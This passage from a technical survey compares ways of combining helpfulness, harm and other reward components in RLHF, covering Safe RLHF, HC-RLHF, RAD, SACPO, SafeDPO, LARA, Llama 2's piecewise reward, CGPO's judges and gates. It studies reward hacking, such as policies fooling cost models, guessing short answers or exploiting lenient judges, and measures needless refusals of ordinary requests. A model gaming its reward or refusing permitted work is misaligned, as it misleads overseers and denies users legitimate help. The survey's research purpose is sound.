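| Harmlessness | +238 | +268 |

On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 364 points means winning about 89% of comparisons, and 238 points means about 80%. These large gains come from new data, red-teaming and the constraint together. Annotation cost about $70,000, and no run repeated all three rounds with fixed weights.

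In a smaller experiment, Dai and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights by training on $R - \nu C$ with seven fixed values of $\nu$: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest and three highest values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the resulting models' win rates against Alpaca-7B were still below Safe RLHF's. The grid is coarse, with no values between 2 and 5.

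### A tolerance for harm is not a proxy point

The limits of 0 and −3 reflect how much harm the developers will accept. If we read the cost as the log odds that a response is harmful, a response at 0 has a 50% chance of being harmful and one at −3 has about a 5% chance. Unlike proxy points, these limits don't mark where the helpfulness score or the cost model stops being reliable.

The constraint doesn't prevent overoptimization of either model. The helpfulness score has no ceiling, so training keeps raising it as long as the run continues and the KL penalty allows. The policy can also meet the cost limit by producing text that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. In the last round, the cost model misclassified about one response in seven on its own test set.

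To find a model that had trained enough without being overoptimized, Dai and colleagues compared checkpoints from a run, using a small human evaluation and separate reward and cost models trained on data from all three rounds. Retraining the reward and cost models used in training each round should also have helped limit overoptimization. A developer who had measured a proxy point for helpfulness could use it as a ceiling on the helpfulness reward, alongside the limit on harm.

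### Refusals and a single price for harm

A policy can easily lower its average harm score by refusing requests. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* observes that Safe RLHF often yields harmless but unhelpful responses. The paper's theory assumes that some policy can satisfy the safety limit by a margin, which it justifies by noting that a policy can always refuse risky requests.

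The helpfulness score should discourage needless refusals, but the multiplier gives harm the same weight on every prompt. For example, if the multiplier is 0.5, the policy favors the response with the higher $R - 0.5C$, where $R$ is the helpfulness score and $C$ is the harm score.

| Prompt and response | Helpfulness | Cost | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question: answer | 3 | −2 | 4 |
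| Harmless question: refusal | 1 | −8 | **5** |
| Dangerous question: answer | 6 | +4 | **4** |
| Dangerous question: refusal | −1 | −8 | 3 |

The policy refuses the harmless question and answers the dangerous one. Raising the multiplier to 2 makes it refuse both. The problem is that a safe response can still earn points by becoming even safer. If we count every cost below zero as zero, a multiplier of 2 makes the policy answer the harmless question and refuse the dangerous one. The harmless answer then scores 3 against 1 for refusing, while the dangerous answer scores −2 against −1. The average of these truncated costs can't be negative, so the limit would need to be a small positive number. Truncation also depends heavily on the cost model placing its boundary correctly.

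A response that begins with a refusal can also be harmful. When red-teamers asked Beaver-v1 about the ideal murder weapon, it said it couldn't answer and then discussed which weapons would be suitable. Dai and colleagues describe such responses as an intermediate stage in training a model to be both helpful and harmless.

Needless refusals are easy to miss if the evaluation contains mostly dangerous prompts. In early experiments for the stepwise alignment paper, safe models received helpfulness ratings on such prompts that the researchers considered too high, so they measured helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 adversarial ones. Safe RLHF's evaluation used the same prompts for both, so some of its measured gain in helpfulness may really be a gain in safety. A developer can check for needless refusals by tracking the refusal rate on ordinary prompts, and could also cap that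 rate.

### What an average limit allows

When the limit applies to average cost, very safe responses can offset very harmful ones. A policy meets a limit of −3 exactly if every response has a cost of −3, but also if 95% of responses have a cost of −4 and 5% have a cost of +16. In a public service that answers a million questions a day, the second policy would produce 50,000 seriously harmful answers daily.

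Limiting the share of responses with harm scores above zero would prevent harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones, but it would treat a mildly rude answer and bomb-making instructions as equally bad. Enforcing a limit on each response would require a gate, because a Lagrange multiplier acts only on averages. Two extensions of Safe RLHF keep the multiplier but change the quantity it constrains.

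### High-confidence limits

Training measures the average cost on a sample, so a model that appears to meet the limit may exceed it on new prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) proposes HC-RLHF to control this risk. The developer picks a limit $\tau$ and an acceptable failure probability $\delta$, and the method returns a model whose true average cost exceeds $\tau$ with probability at most $\delta$.

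It sets aside some prompts and trains on the rest. On the held-out prompts, it computes an upper confidence bound on the average cost,

$$\bar{C} + t_{1-\delta}\,\frac{S}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where $S$ is the standard deviation of the cost, $m$ is the number of prompts and $t_{1-\delta}$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 5 and $\delta = 0.1$, the measured average has to be only about 0.1 below the limit to pass.

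To make passing more likely, training uses a stricter constraint:

$$\bar{C} + K S \le \tau$$

$K$ depends on $\delta$, the batch size and the number of held-out prompts. With the paper's settings and a batch of 128, $K$ would be about 0.5 in this example, so the training target would be an average about 2.5 points below the limit. Ordinary dual ascent adjusts the multiplier on this stricter constraint.

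In 30 trials with a small model, a limit of 0 and $\delta = 0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. A true failure rate of 10% would produce no failures in 30 trials about 4% of the time. In another test, with one run per limit, HC-RLHF met limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, while Safe RLHF failed to meet the last two. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's response more helpful on 55 of 100 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 30. It judged HC-RLHF's response more harmless on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29.

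Some of HC-RLHF's advantage here probably comes from training toward a lower average cost, and Safe RLHF with a lower limit might have done as well. The guarantee comes entirely from the held-out test, so a developer could train the model with any other method and apply the same test afterward. But if the model fails the test and the developer keeps retraining and testing on the same prompts, an unsafe model may eventually pass by chance.

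The guarantee also covers only the average, so some responses can still be very harmful. It assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in training, which Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge may not hold if people rephrase requests to evade detection. It also applies to the learned cost rather than to actual harm. Their cost model learns only from rankings, without the safe and unsafe labels, so a cost of zero need not mark the boundary between safe and unsafe responses.

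### Limits on the whole distribution

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, address rare, severe harm with Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD). RAD compares the trained policy's costs with the reference policy's at every *quantile*, rather than comparing their averages. The 90% quantile, for example, is the cost that 90% of responses do not exceed. If no quantile is higher under the trained policy, its costs are better in the sense of *first-order stochastic dominance*, which means that the trained policy is no more likely than the reference policy to exceed any given level of harm.

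Let $Q_0(q)$ and $Q_\pi(q)$ be the quantiles under the reference policy and the trained policy. We can add up the improvements and the deteriorations separately:

$$I = \int_0^1 \max\big(0,\,Q_0(q)-Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq, \qquad W = \int_0^1 \max\big(0,\,Q_\pi(q)-Q_0(q)\big)\,dq$$

$I - W$ is the fall in the average cost. Dominance requires $W = 0$, but RAD requires $I \ge \kappa$ for a margin $\kappa$ that the developer chooses. Dual ascent raises the multiplier while $I < \kappa$.

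With equal weight on all quantiles, RAD's constraint is looser than a limit on average cost with the same margin. It accepts every policy that the average limit accepts, and some that the average limit rejects. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses have a cost of 0 and 10% have a cost of 5. A new policy lowers the first group's cost to −12 and raises the second's to 20. The improvement is $0.9 \times 12 = 10.8$, which satisfies a margin of 10 even though the worst tenth of responses has become much worse. The average cost falls by only 9.3, so a limit that requires a fall of 10 would reject this policy. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the average falls by at least $\kappa$ if $W$ is zero. They also report that $W$ typically approaches zero near the end of training, but a developer should measure it to confirm this.

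Giving the higher quantiles more weight controls severe harm. If all the weight is on the worst tenth of responses, the policy in the example shows no improvement and fails. The average harm of the worst responses is called the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR).

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B with seven weightings and three random seeds. RAD had to improve by 10, and Safe RLHF had to reach an average cost of −10. These requirements are comparable because the reference policy's average cost was about zero. GPT-4o-mini then compared responses to adversarial prompts from HarmBench, a benchmark not used in training. The table shows four of the seven weightings.

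| Method | Responses the cost model rates safe | HarmBench: less harmful than Safe RLHF | HarmBench: more harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | | |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38.0% | 39.8% |
| RAD, one high quantile | 88% | 39.6% | 31.8% |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 28.6% | 24.9% |
| RAD, weights rising exponentially | 96% | 28.0% | 19.9% |

Equal weights did not help, which is consistent with the looser constraint. CVaR gave the highest share of safe responses and lowered the cost of the worst responses, but it had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF and a lower win rate under the reward model. Exponential weighting left helpfulness about the same. Most of the HarmBench differences are small compared with the variation between seeds.

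RAD also needs more data for each update, because the highest quantiles depend on the rarest responses. In a batch of 128, the worst 1% is about one response.

### Training on preference pairs directly

Safe RLHF has to run a policy, a reference policy, a reward model, a cost model and their value functions together. Several methods avoid this with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains the policy on labeled pairs without sampling new responses. DPO relies on the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which makes a response's reward equal to $\beta$ times its log ratio plus a term that is the same for every response to a prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one response's reward from another's. Putting this difference into the usual comparison loss gives

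$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

which contains only the policy and the reference policy. With a safety constraint, the question is where the multiplier goes.

SACPO, the method in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, runs DPO twice, first on helpfulness pairs and then on safety pairs. The second run uses the helpful policy from the first as its reference and replaces $\beta$ with $\beta/\lambda$, so a larger multiplier $\lambda$ lets it move further from the helpful policy. The multiplier stays fixed during training, so the developer has to try several values.

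A variant called P-SACPO trains only one very cautious model, using a large multiplier $\bar\lambda$, then averages its parameters with those of the helpful model. Averaging the two models' log probabilities instead, with weight $q$ on the cautious model, and then normalizing would give exactly the best policy for a multiplier of $q\bar\lambda$. Averaging parameters only approximates this policy, but it produces a model for each new $q$ in seconds, without another training run. The experiments used $\bar\lambda = 10$ and $q$ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75.

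SACPO and Safe RLHF started from the same Alpaca-7B model, and GPT-4 rated SACPO's models as both more helpful and safer. The order of SACPO's two steps made little difference in most settings, as the theory predicts, but with a large multiplier the two orders gave noticeably different results. SACPO does not check the average cost during training, so the developer has to measure afterward whether the model meets the limit.

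**Constrained DPO.** *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) keeps the adaptive multiplier, alternating between running DPO and adjusting the multiplier according to the constraint violation. Changing the multiplier can change which response in a pair has the better combined score, so the method still needs a reward model and a cost model to update the preference data. Liu and colleagues report significantly higher rewards than a Safe RLHF method under the same safety constraint. The stepwise alignment paper argues that repeated optimization takes too long and that noisy evaluations make the multiplier unstable.

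**SafeDPO** has no multiplier and, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it, trains in a single stage. Its data, as *Suan* (2026) sets out, consists of ordinary helpfulness pairs with each response labeled safe or unsafe. If the preferred response is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so the safe response is always preferred. It also adds a margin to the loss for pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. *BSO* (2026) points out that this margin is a heuristic and doesn't follow from the constrained objective. Within such a pair, no amount of helpfulness can make up for being unsafe, which avoids the trade-offs that a single multiplier on harm allows. But the developer can't specify how much average harm to tolerate, and a borderline response counts the same as an extremely harmful one.

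### Applying the multiplier when the model answers

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, leave the language model unchanged. Their method, LARA, samples several responses to each prompt and returns the one with the highest $R - \lambda C$. LARA finds the multiplier $\lambda$ beforehand, using several responses to each prompt in a small calibration set.

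LARA's multiplier minimizes the dual function, as in the one-shot method that Huang and colleagues use before training. The average cost under the best policy never rises as the multiplier increases, so LARA can find the multiplier by binary search. If the average cost at the midpoint of the interval is above the limit, the search continues in the upper half, and otherwise in the lower half. Ten steps narrow the interval from 0 to 2 to a width of about 0.002.

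The calculation assumes a policy that reweights all possible responses exponentially, but picking the best of several samples gives a somewhat different policy. The average harm could therefore fail to meet the limit. The calibrated multiplier did meet it in tests on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Smaller multipliers broke the limit, and larger ones reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. LARA also works with methods that steer the model token by token, but there the multiplier is only a heuristic, and most of those methods gave unhelpful answers.

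On 1,024 test prompts, learned reward and cost models rated LARA's chosen responses as more helpful than SafeDPO's and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best combination of helpfulness and harmlessness. LARA saves the compute needed for training but has to generate and score several responses to every prompt. The multiplier may be wrong if users' prompts differ from the calibration prompts, so Chittepu and colleagues suggest choosing a value from the high end of its estimated range.

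Changing the multiplier made almost no difference to GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the same responses. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models' scores, so it seems to have rated general quality on both scales. This is a reason for caution about the GPT-4 comparisons of SACPO and HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF. If GPT-4 has the same tendency, a model that writes better answers overall could win on both scales without being any safer.

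## Gates, piecewise rules and judges

A Lagrange multiplier enforces a requirement on average, so a single response can fail it and still earn a high total reward. A *gate* is a rule, applied to each response separately, that decides which component counts or whether the response earns any reward at all. In the simplest gate, a response keeps its reward if it passes the requirement and gets zero if it fails, so high scores on other components can't make up for the failure. A gate also needs no multiplier, so training avoids the overshoots and swings that multipliers can cause.

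A gate doesn't guarantee that every response passes. Suppose 90% of the reference policy's responses pass, and each response earns 1 point if it passes and 0 if it fails. The best policy under a KL penalty with weight $\beta$ multiplies the odds of passing by $e^{1/\beta}$, which brings the pass rate to 96% when $\beta$ is 1 and 99.9% when it is 0.2.

### Llama 2's piecewise reward

Meta used an early gate in 2023 to train its Llama 2 chat models. One reward model scored helpfulness and another scored safety, each from 0 to 1. As *Llama 2* (2023) describes, the reward for a response is

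$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is tagged as risky, or if } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score. Meta tagged the prompts that might elicit unsafe responses, and on these only safety counts. On all other prompts, only helpfulness counts unless the safety score falls below 0.15.

Training then takes the logit of the score, $\log\frac{R_c}{1-R_c}$, and *whitens* the results, which normally means shifting and rescaling them so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table applies the rule to three responses with invented scores.

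| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Score that counts | Logit | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt: good answer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary prompt: dangerous answer | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.20 | −1.40 |
| Risky prompt: refusal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

The dangerous answer has the highest helpfulness score and the lowest reward. Meta found that whitening made training more stable and helped balance the reward against the KL penalty. The KL coefficient was 0.01 for the two smaller models, so a log ratio of 100 lowers a response's reward by one standard deviation.

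Meta evaluated the cut-off on a labeled safety test set. Of the responses that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe, but only 55% of all unsafe responses scored that low. An unsafe response to an untagged prompt therefore has about a 45% chance of receiving its full helpfulness score. The 89% figure depends on how common unsafe responses are. If half of the test set was unsafe, these figures imply that about 7% of safe responses fall below the cut-off. At the same rates, in ordinary conversation with, say, 2% unsafe responses, only about one in seven responses below the cut-off would be unsafe.

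### CGPO

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024) replaced the cut-off with a set of *judges*, each of which returns pass or fail on one requirement. In their method, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), a response that fails any judge receives no reward.

A response that passes earns a *calibrated reward*. Raw scores from a reward model are hard to compare across prompts, because a score of 4 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. CGPO therefore compares each response $y$ with a baseline response $\bar{y}$ to the same prompt:

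$$R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar{y})\big)$$

The baseline can be a good response from the training data or one that the reference policy wrote before training began. The result estimates the probability that a person would prefer the new response. It lies between 0 and 1, so one extreme raw score can't dominate an update.

CGPO then reduces the reward as a response moves away from the reference policy:

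$$R(x,y) = \mathbb{1}(\text{all judges pass}) \cdot R_{\text{calib}}(x,y) \cdot \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)}{\mathrm{KL}_{\max}}\right)$$

The last factor reaches zero when the log ratio equals the limit $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$. Beyond that point, even a correct and popular response earns nothing.

In one of the paper's examples, the reward model scored a wrong solution to a math problem 4.75 and a correct one 4.59. The table uses these two scores, with the correct solution as the baseline. The log ratios, the limit of 20 and the other two responses are invented.

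| Response | Raw score | Calibrated | Judge | Log ratio | Reward | Reward minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4.75 | 0.54 | Fail | 4 | 0 | −0.19 |
| Right | 4.59 | 0.50 | Pass | 4 | 0.40 | +0.21 |
| Right and clearer | 5.59 | 0.73 | Pass | 10 | 0.37 | +0.17 |
| Right, but far from the reference policy | 6.59 | 0.88 | Pass | 22 | 0 | −0.19 |

In another example, the task was to write a program that recognizes perfect cubes. The reward model ranked a program with a long, faulty list of memorized cubes above one that computes a root. The paper marks the second program as high quality, but it takes a square root instead of a cube root, so it gives the wrong answer for 27. A few tests would have rejected both programs.

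CGPO has three optimizers:

- CRPG, a policy-gradient method, uses the rewards in the table and subtracts their average over the batch. Xu and colleagues prove that violations become vanishingly rare as training continues, on the assumption that the best policy passes every judge with certainty.
- CODPO applies DPO to freshly sampled responses. It pairs the highest-scoring response that passes with the lowest-scoring one that fails, and skips prompts on which nothing passes.
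- CRRAFT discards responses that fail a judge or exceed the KL limit, then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring one left. If none is left, it uses the baseline response, provided that one passes.

### Different judges for different tasks

CGPO sorts the prompts into tasks and gives each task its own reward model, judges, KL limit and number of responses per prompt.

| Task | Reward model | What the judges check |
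|---|---|---|
| General chat | Helpfulness | Style, needless refusals, facts |
| Instruction following | Helpfulness | Over 30 types of checkable instruction |
| Math and code | Helpfulness | Final answers, unit tests |
| User engagement | Engagement | Style, needless refusals |
| Harmful requests | Safety | Safety violations |

CGPO uses programs to check instruction following, math and code, and language models to check refusals, facts and safety. It gets a language model's verdict by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the "pass" and "fail" tokens, which is less random than sampling a token.

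This arrangement keeps a helpfulness score from interfering with training on harmful requests. But all the tasks train the same model, and CGPO adds up their gradients using fixed weights that the developer has to choose.

### The five-task experiment

Xu and colleagues started from the pretrained Llama 3.0 70B, fine-tuned it on example responses, and gave it a short warm-up with DPO. They then ran PPO and the three versions of CGPO for 600 steps each. A longer DPO run served as another baseline. In the table, HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, run with or without four worked examples in the prompt. The last two rows are error rates, so lower is better.

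| Result (%) | DPO | PPO | CRPG | CRRAFT | CODPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval-2 (chat) | 16.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 | 43.2 | 18.1 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult requests) | 18.3 | 24.3 | 31.2 | 36.8 | 16.8 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 79 | 81 | 83 | 83 | 70 |
| MATH | 45 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 46 |
| HumanEval, no examples | 59 | 0.6 | 76 | 70 | 57 |
| HumanEval, four examples | 70 | 66 | 71 | 68 | 67 |
| MBPP, no examples | 49 | 0.2 | 63 | 57 | 51 |
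| MBPP, four examples | 60 | 62 | 62 | 58 | 55 |
| Safety violations | 2 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Needless refusals | 17 | 12 | 4 | 12 | 24 |

The PPO-trained model's coding scores fell almost to zero when the prompt contained no examples. With four examples, it solved about as many problems as models trained with the other methods, so it could evidently still program. Without examples, it may have written its code in a form that the tests could not run.

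The gains over PPO elsewhere were uneven. CRRAFT did much better on chat, but most differences on math and instruction following were one or two points. The paper's abstract reports a gain of 7.4 points on AlpacaEval-2, but its results table shows 1.1 for CRPG and 18.4 for CRRAFT. CRPG had the fewest needless refusals and the most safety violations. CODPO had the opposite pattern and fell below the DPO baseline on several tests.

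PPO used no judges and a single reward model for every task, so this comparison changes several things at once. In a separate test, Xu and colleagues removed all the judges from CRPG and kept everything else the same. After about 180 steps, its zero-shot coding scores fell much as PPO's had. Math scores still rose, but by less than with judges.

The judges therefore prevented the collapse. It's less clear that the gate did, because the judges also used correct answers and unit tests, which the reward model never had. A weighted sum that included the same test results might also have prevented it.

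### The same scores in a gate and in a sum

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, gave a gate and several other rules the same two scores. They trained Qwen3-4B on math problems with one point for a correct answer and one for using fewer than 200 tokens. With $C$ for correctness and $B$ for brevity, both 0 or 1, their gate pays

$$R = C\,\frac{1+\lambda B}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, a correct short answer earns 1, a correct long one earns 0.5, and a wrong one earns 0 at any length.

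| Reward | Problems solved in four tries | Average length (tokens) | Responses both correct and brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.6% | 497 | 0.3% |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 | 11.8% |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 | 20.7% |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 21.3% | 9 | 20.0% |
| Paid only if both pass | 21.9% | 9 | 20.5% |
| Lagrangian method | 22.2% | 9 | 20.6% |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 | 33.2% |

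Under most of the rules, the model learned to guess an answer and stop. The gate cut the average length by 44% and lowered accuracy by about five points.

A weight of 0.1 on brevity was no better than an equal weight, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong and one of them is short. The short one earns $w$ and the others earn nothing, so its advantage is

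$$\frac{w - w/8}{w\sqrt{7}/8} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.6$$

The weight cancels, so the short guess gets the same advantage as a correct solution would in a group where no other response earned any reward. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) also notes that length penalties under GRPO often lead to a sudden drop in length and accuracy.

Rewarding a response only when both scores pass is also a gate, and it failed. Correct but long solutions get no reward under this rule, and they are most of what the model can produce early in training, so most of the reward probably went to lucky guesses. The main requirement should gate the secondary one, and a response that meets only the main requirement should still get some reward. The Lagrangian result is weak evidence against constraints in general, because it comes from one adaptation of the method by Moskovitz and colleagues, and how well constraints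 work depends on their thresholds and learning rates.

The gate also protected against a faulty component. When Li and colleagues gave an extra point for any negative final answer, training on the equal sum made nearly all answers negative. The 0.9/0.1 weighting failed the same way on a smaller model but happened to work on Qwen3-4B. On both models, the gate kept accuracy at about the level of training on correctness alone. In programming, adding a bonus for fast code in an equal sum cut the share of problems Qwen3-4B solved in four tries from 59.3% to 35.0%. With the gate, the share was 59.5%.

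A gate only helps if the developer chooses the right component to control the others. Li and colleagues train briefly on each component alone and choose the one that changes the model least per token, because they expect that exploiting a faulty score requires unusual text. This method chose correctness every time, though they warn that a small change doesn't prove a component is trustworthy. The secondary rewards were also artificial, and most tasks have no exact check of correctness.

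*What Broke & Why* reports a similar experience with a search agent. Once the bonuses for good behavior depended on a correct answer, the agent could no longer raise its reward by getting worse. A gate can also save compute. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) calculates a compute-intensive bonus only for responses that pass the gate, which are a small share of all responses early in training.

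### Jumps at the cut-off

A gate on a continuous score can turn a small difference in that score into a large difference in reward. Under Llama 2's rule, suppose a response to an ordinary prompt has a helpfulness score of 0.90. If its safety score drops from 0.16 to 0.14, the reward switches from the helpfulness score to the safety score, and its logit falls from 2.20 to −1.82. Noise could easily move the safety score that much. Above the cut-off, the safety score has no effect on the reward, whether it is 0.16 or 0.99.

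The rule can even give a response a higher reward when it becomes less safe. If the helpfulness score is 0.05, the logit is −2.94 when the rule uses that score, but −1.82 when safety falls below the cut-off and the rule uses a safety score of 0.14 instead. Using the lower of the two scores below the cut-off would fix this.

A *soft gate* replaces the jump with a slope. It multiplies the reward by $\sigma(k(s-\tau))$, where $s$ is the score, $\tau$ the cut-off and $k$ the steepness. *Grounding the Score* (2026) uses a cut-off of 0.5 and a steepness of 10, so a score of 0.3 keeps 12% of the reward, 0.5 keeps half and 0.7 keeps 88%. Accuracy changed little for cut-offs between 0.4 and 0.6. The paper uses the gate to evaluate steps of visual reasoning, not to train a policy.

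*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) tested the idea in RLHF. Multiplying the reward by a length factor shortened responses and matched the task reward of ordinary GRPO. Adding a length bonus gated by a hard cut-off led to lower task rewards and overly short responses at every cut-off tested. The two designs are equivalent when the reward is pass-or-fail.

A soft gate again allows some trade-offs between components. A response with a reward of 9 and a score of 0.3 still gets about 1.1 after gating, more than the 0.88 that a response with a reward of 1 and a score of 0.7 gets. Keeping the reward between 0 and 1, as CGPO does, limits these trade-offs.

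The gated reward must also never be negative. If a response has a reward of −2, a gate that multiplies it by 0.12 raises it to −0.24, so the response scores higher for failing the requirement. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) encountered this problem with a robot and rewrote its penalties as positive rewards. CGPO's calibrated reward is always positive, but a raw reward-model score often isn't.

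### When almost nothing passes

If a response passes with probability $p$, all $G$ responses to a prompt fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. At a pass rate of 1%, every response fails in 92% of groups of eight and 53% of groups of 64. Such a group provides no learning signal for GRPO, because every response has the same reward.

Combining several gates leaves fewer responses with any reward. If five independent judges each pass half of the responses, only about 3% pass all five. *What Broke & Why* describes a gate as a fix for reward hacking but warns that it can recreate the problem of having no reward at the start of training. The paper's own gate worked because its correctness score gave partial credit, so a reasonable share of responses earned some reward.

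*CIGPO* (2026) reports a complete deadlock in training an agent to answer questions over several turns. By step 200, the model was producing garbled text, and the average reward was −2.0, the penalty for breaking the required format. Because no response did better than the others in its group, every group had zero advantage, the policy loss was zero, and the model could not recover.

CIGPO rewards useful evidence gathering at intermediate turns, so that responses can earn different rewards even when every final answer fails. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly scores individual reasoning steps, but only when every answer in a group is wrong. When a group contains both passes and failures, it uses the final-answer check instead, which limits how much the policy can gain by exploiting the step scores.

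Easier prompts, partial credit and examples of good responses also help here, as they do for a component stuck below its floor. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) argues that pass-or-fail grading is too coarse for many multi-part instructions. CGPO samples more responses for tasks that need more exploration. Its final results were better after a DPO warm-up than when it started from the fine-tuned model, on every test except GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

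### Errors in the judge

A gate gives full credit to any wrong answer the judge accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies this with a task in which a model replaces each digit in a string according to a rule. The judge checks only the last digit, so it accepts every correct answer but also many wrong ones.

In the idealized update from Lu and Jiang's covariance law, the probabilities of two responses with the same reward grow by the same factor. Suppose that before training, 5% of responses are correct, 10% pass with only the last digit right, and the rest fail. Training can raise the pass rate to 100%, but wrong answers will still outnumber correct ones two to one. In a real model, the easier behavior might increase faster.

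Some of CGPO's judges have similar loopholes. The fact judge checks whether a response contains the right answer, so listing several possible answers might pass. The math judge makes the opposite error when it rejects a correct answer for being in the wrong format. Xu and colleagues accept these rejections because they teach the model to follow instructions. But if five judges each independently reject 5% of good responses, together they reject about 23%.

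One remedy is to audit some of the responses that pass, with a human reviewer or a slower, more careful check. Suppose the developer audits a random 10% and subtracts 10 points from each audited response that should have failed. A wrongly accepted response then earns 1 point for passing and loses an expected 1 point to the audit, so it earns zero on average. The rare large penalties make training noisier, so auditing a larger share with smaller penalties is better if the developer has the resources.

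### Adding rules to the reward instead

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method from OpenAI that also checks specific requirements but adds the results to the reward. A language model estimates the probability that each of a set of statements is true of a response, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". The total reward is a helpfulness score plus a weighted sum of these probabilities.

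Mu and colleagues fit the weights to examples before training. For each prompt, they generate an ideal response, two flawed ones and an unacceptable one, and choose weights that make the better response in each pair score at least 1 point higher. If the helpfulness model gives 1 point to an ideal refusal and 3 to a dangerous answer, the rules must give the refusal at least 3 more points than the dangerous answer. The total reward is still a sum, so if that margin is 3 and the policy later produces a dangerous answer with a helpfulness score of 5, that answer will outscore the refusal.

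Researchers on the team rated the trained models without knowing which was which. F1 here is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Ordinary requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules avoided most of the needless refusals that the human labels caused. The gain of 1.3 points over helpfulness data alone is only slightly larger than its standard error, but the rules did make the model safer. The researchers needed only 518 human-labeled responses, which they used to refine the grader's instructions.

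The smallest grader classified 44% of the statements correctly and the largest 94%, and larger graders led to fewer needless refusals. Summing the rules makes sense for refusal style, since a refusal without an apology is worse than one with an apology but still better than a dangerous answer.

### Choosing a gate, a constraint or a weight

A gate suits a requirement whose failure makes a response worthless or dangerous, such as giving the correct answer to a math problem or leaving out working instructions for a weapon. A judge must also be able to check the requirement reliably on a single response. If two careful people often disagree about whether a response passes, a gate will turn their disagreement into large, random differences in reward.

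The policy also has to pass the gate often enough. With eight responses per prompt, a pass rate of 25% leaves only 10% of groups without a passing response. If the pass rate is lower, a developer can begin with partial credit or a floor on the pass rate, and switch to a gate once enough responses pass.

A constraint on the average is better for properties that can only be measured across many responses. Refusing one borderline request may be reasonable, but refusing 15% of ordinary requests is a problem, and no judge can detect it from a single refusal. A constraint on the average also suits a component with a proxy point, because the proxy point is itself an average. Safe RLHF's limit on average harm is suitable when the developer accepts some mild failures, but severe failures need a gate as well.

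Weights are enough for preferences the developer would trade off against each other. They are easier to justify when each component has a narrow range, because a poor choice of weights can then do only limited harm.

A reward can combine a gate, a bonus and a ceiling. A coding model might earn nothing unless its program passes the tests, earn a small bonus for clear comments if it does, and have a ceiling on its average response length. If a gated component has its own floor or ceiling, its average should include only the responses that pass the gate. Otherwise every failed response counts as a zero, and the multiplier for a floor on clear comments will rise because the code is wrong, even if the comments are clear.

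## Adjusting weights without thresholds

Measuring a proxy point takes exploratory runs and reference scores, and many developers have neither. Several methods adjust the component weights using only statistics that training already produces, such as how much a component's score varies within a group of responses or how close its average is to the maximum. Developers can use these statistics to judge how much further a component's score might rise, but not whether that would improve the responses.

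### One batch, two scales

The simplest of these methods changes how GRPO computes advantages. In this hypothetical group of four responses to one prompt, the correctness reward is 0 or 1 and the style score ranges from 0 to 10.

| Response | Correctness | Style | Sum | Advantage, sum normalized | Advantage, each component normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 7 | 8 | −1.41 | −0.74 |
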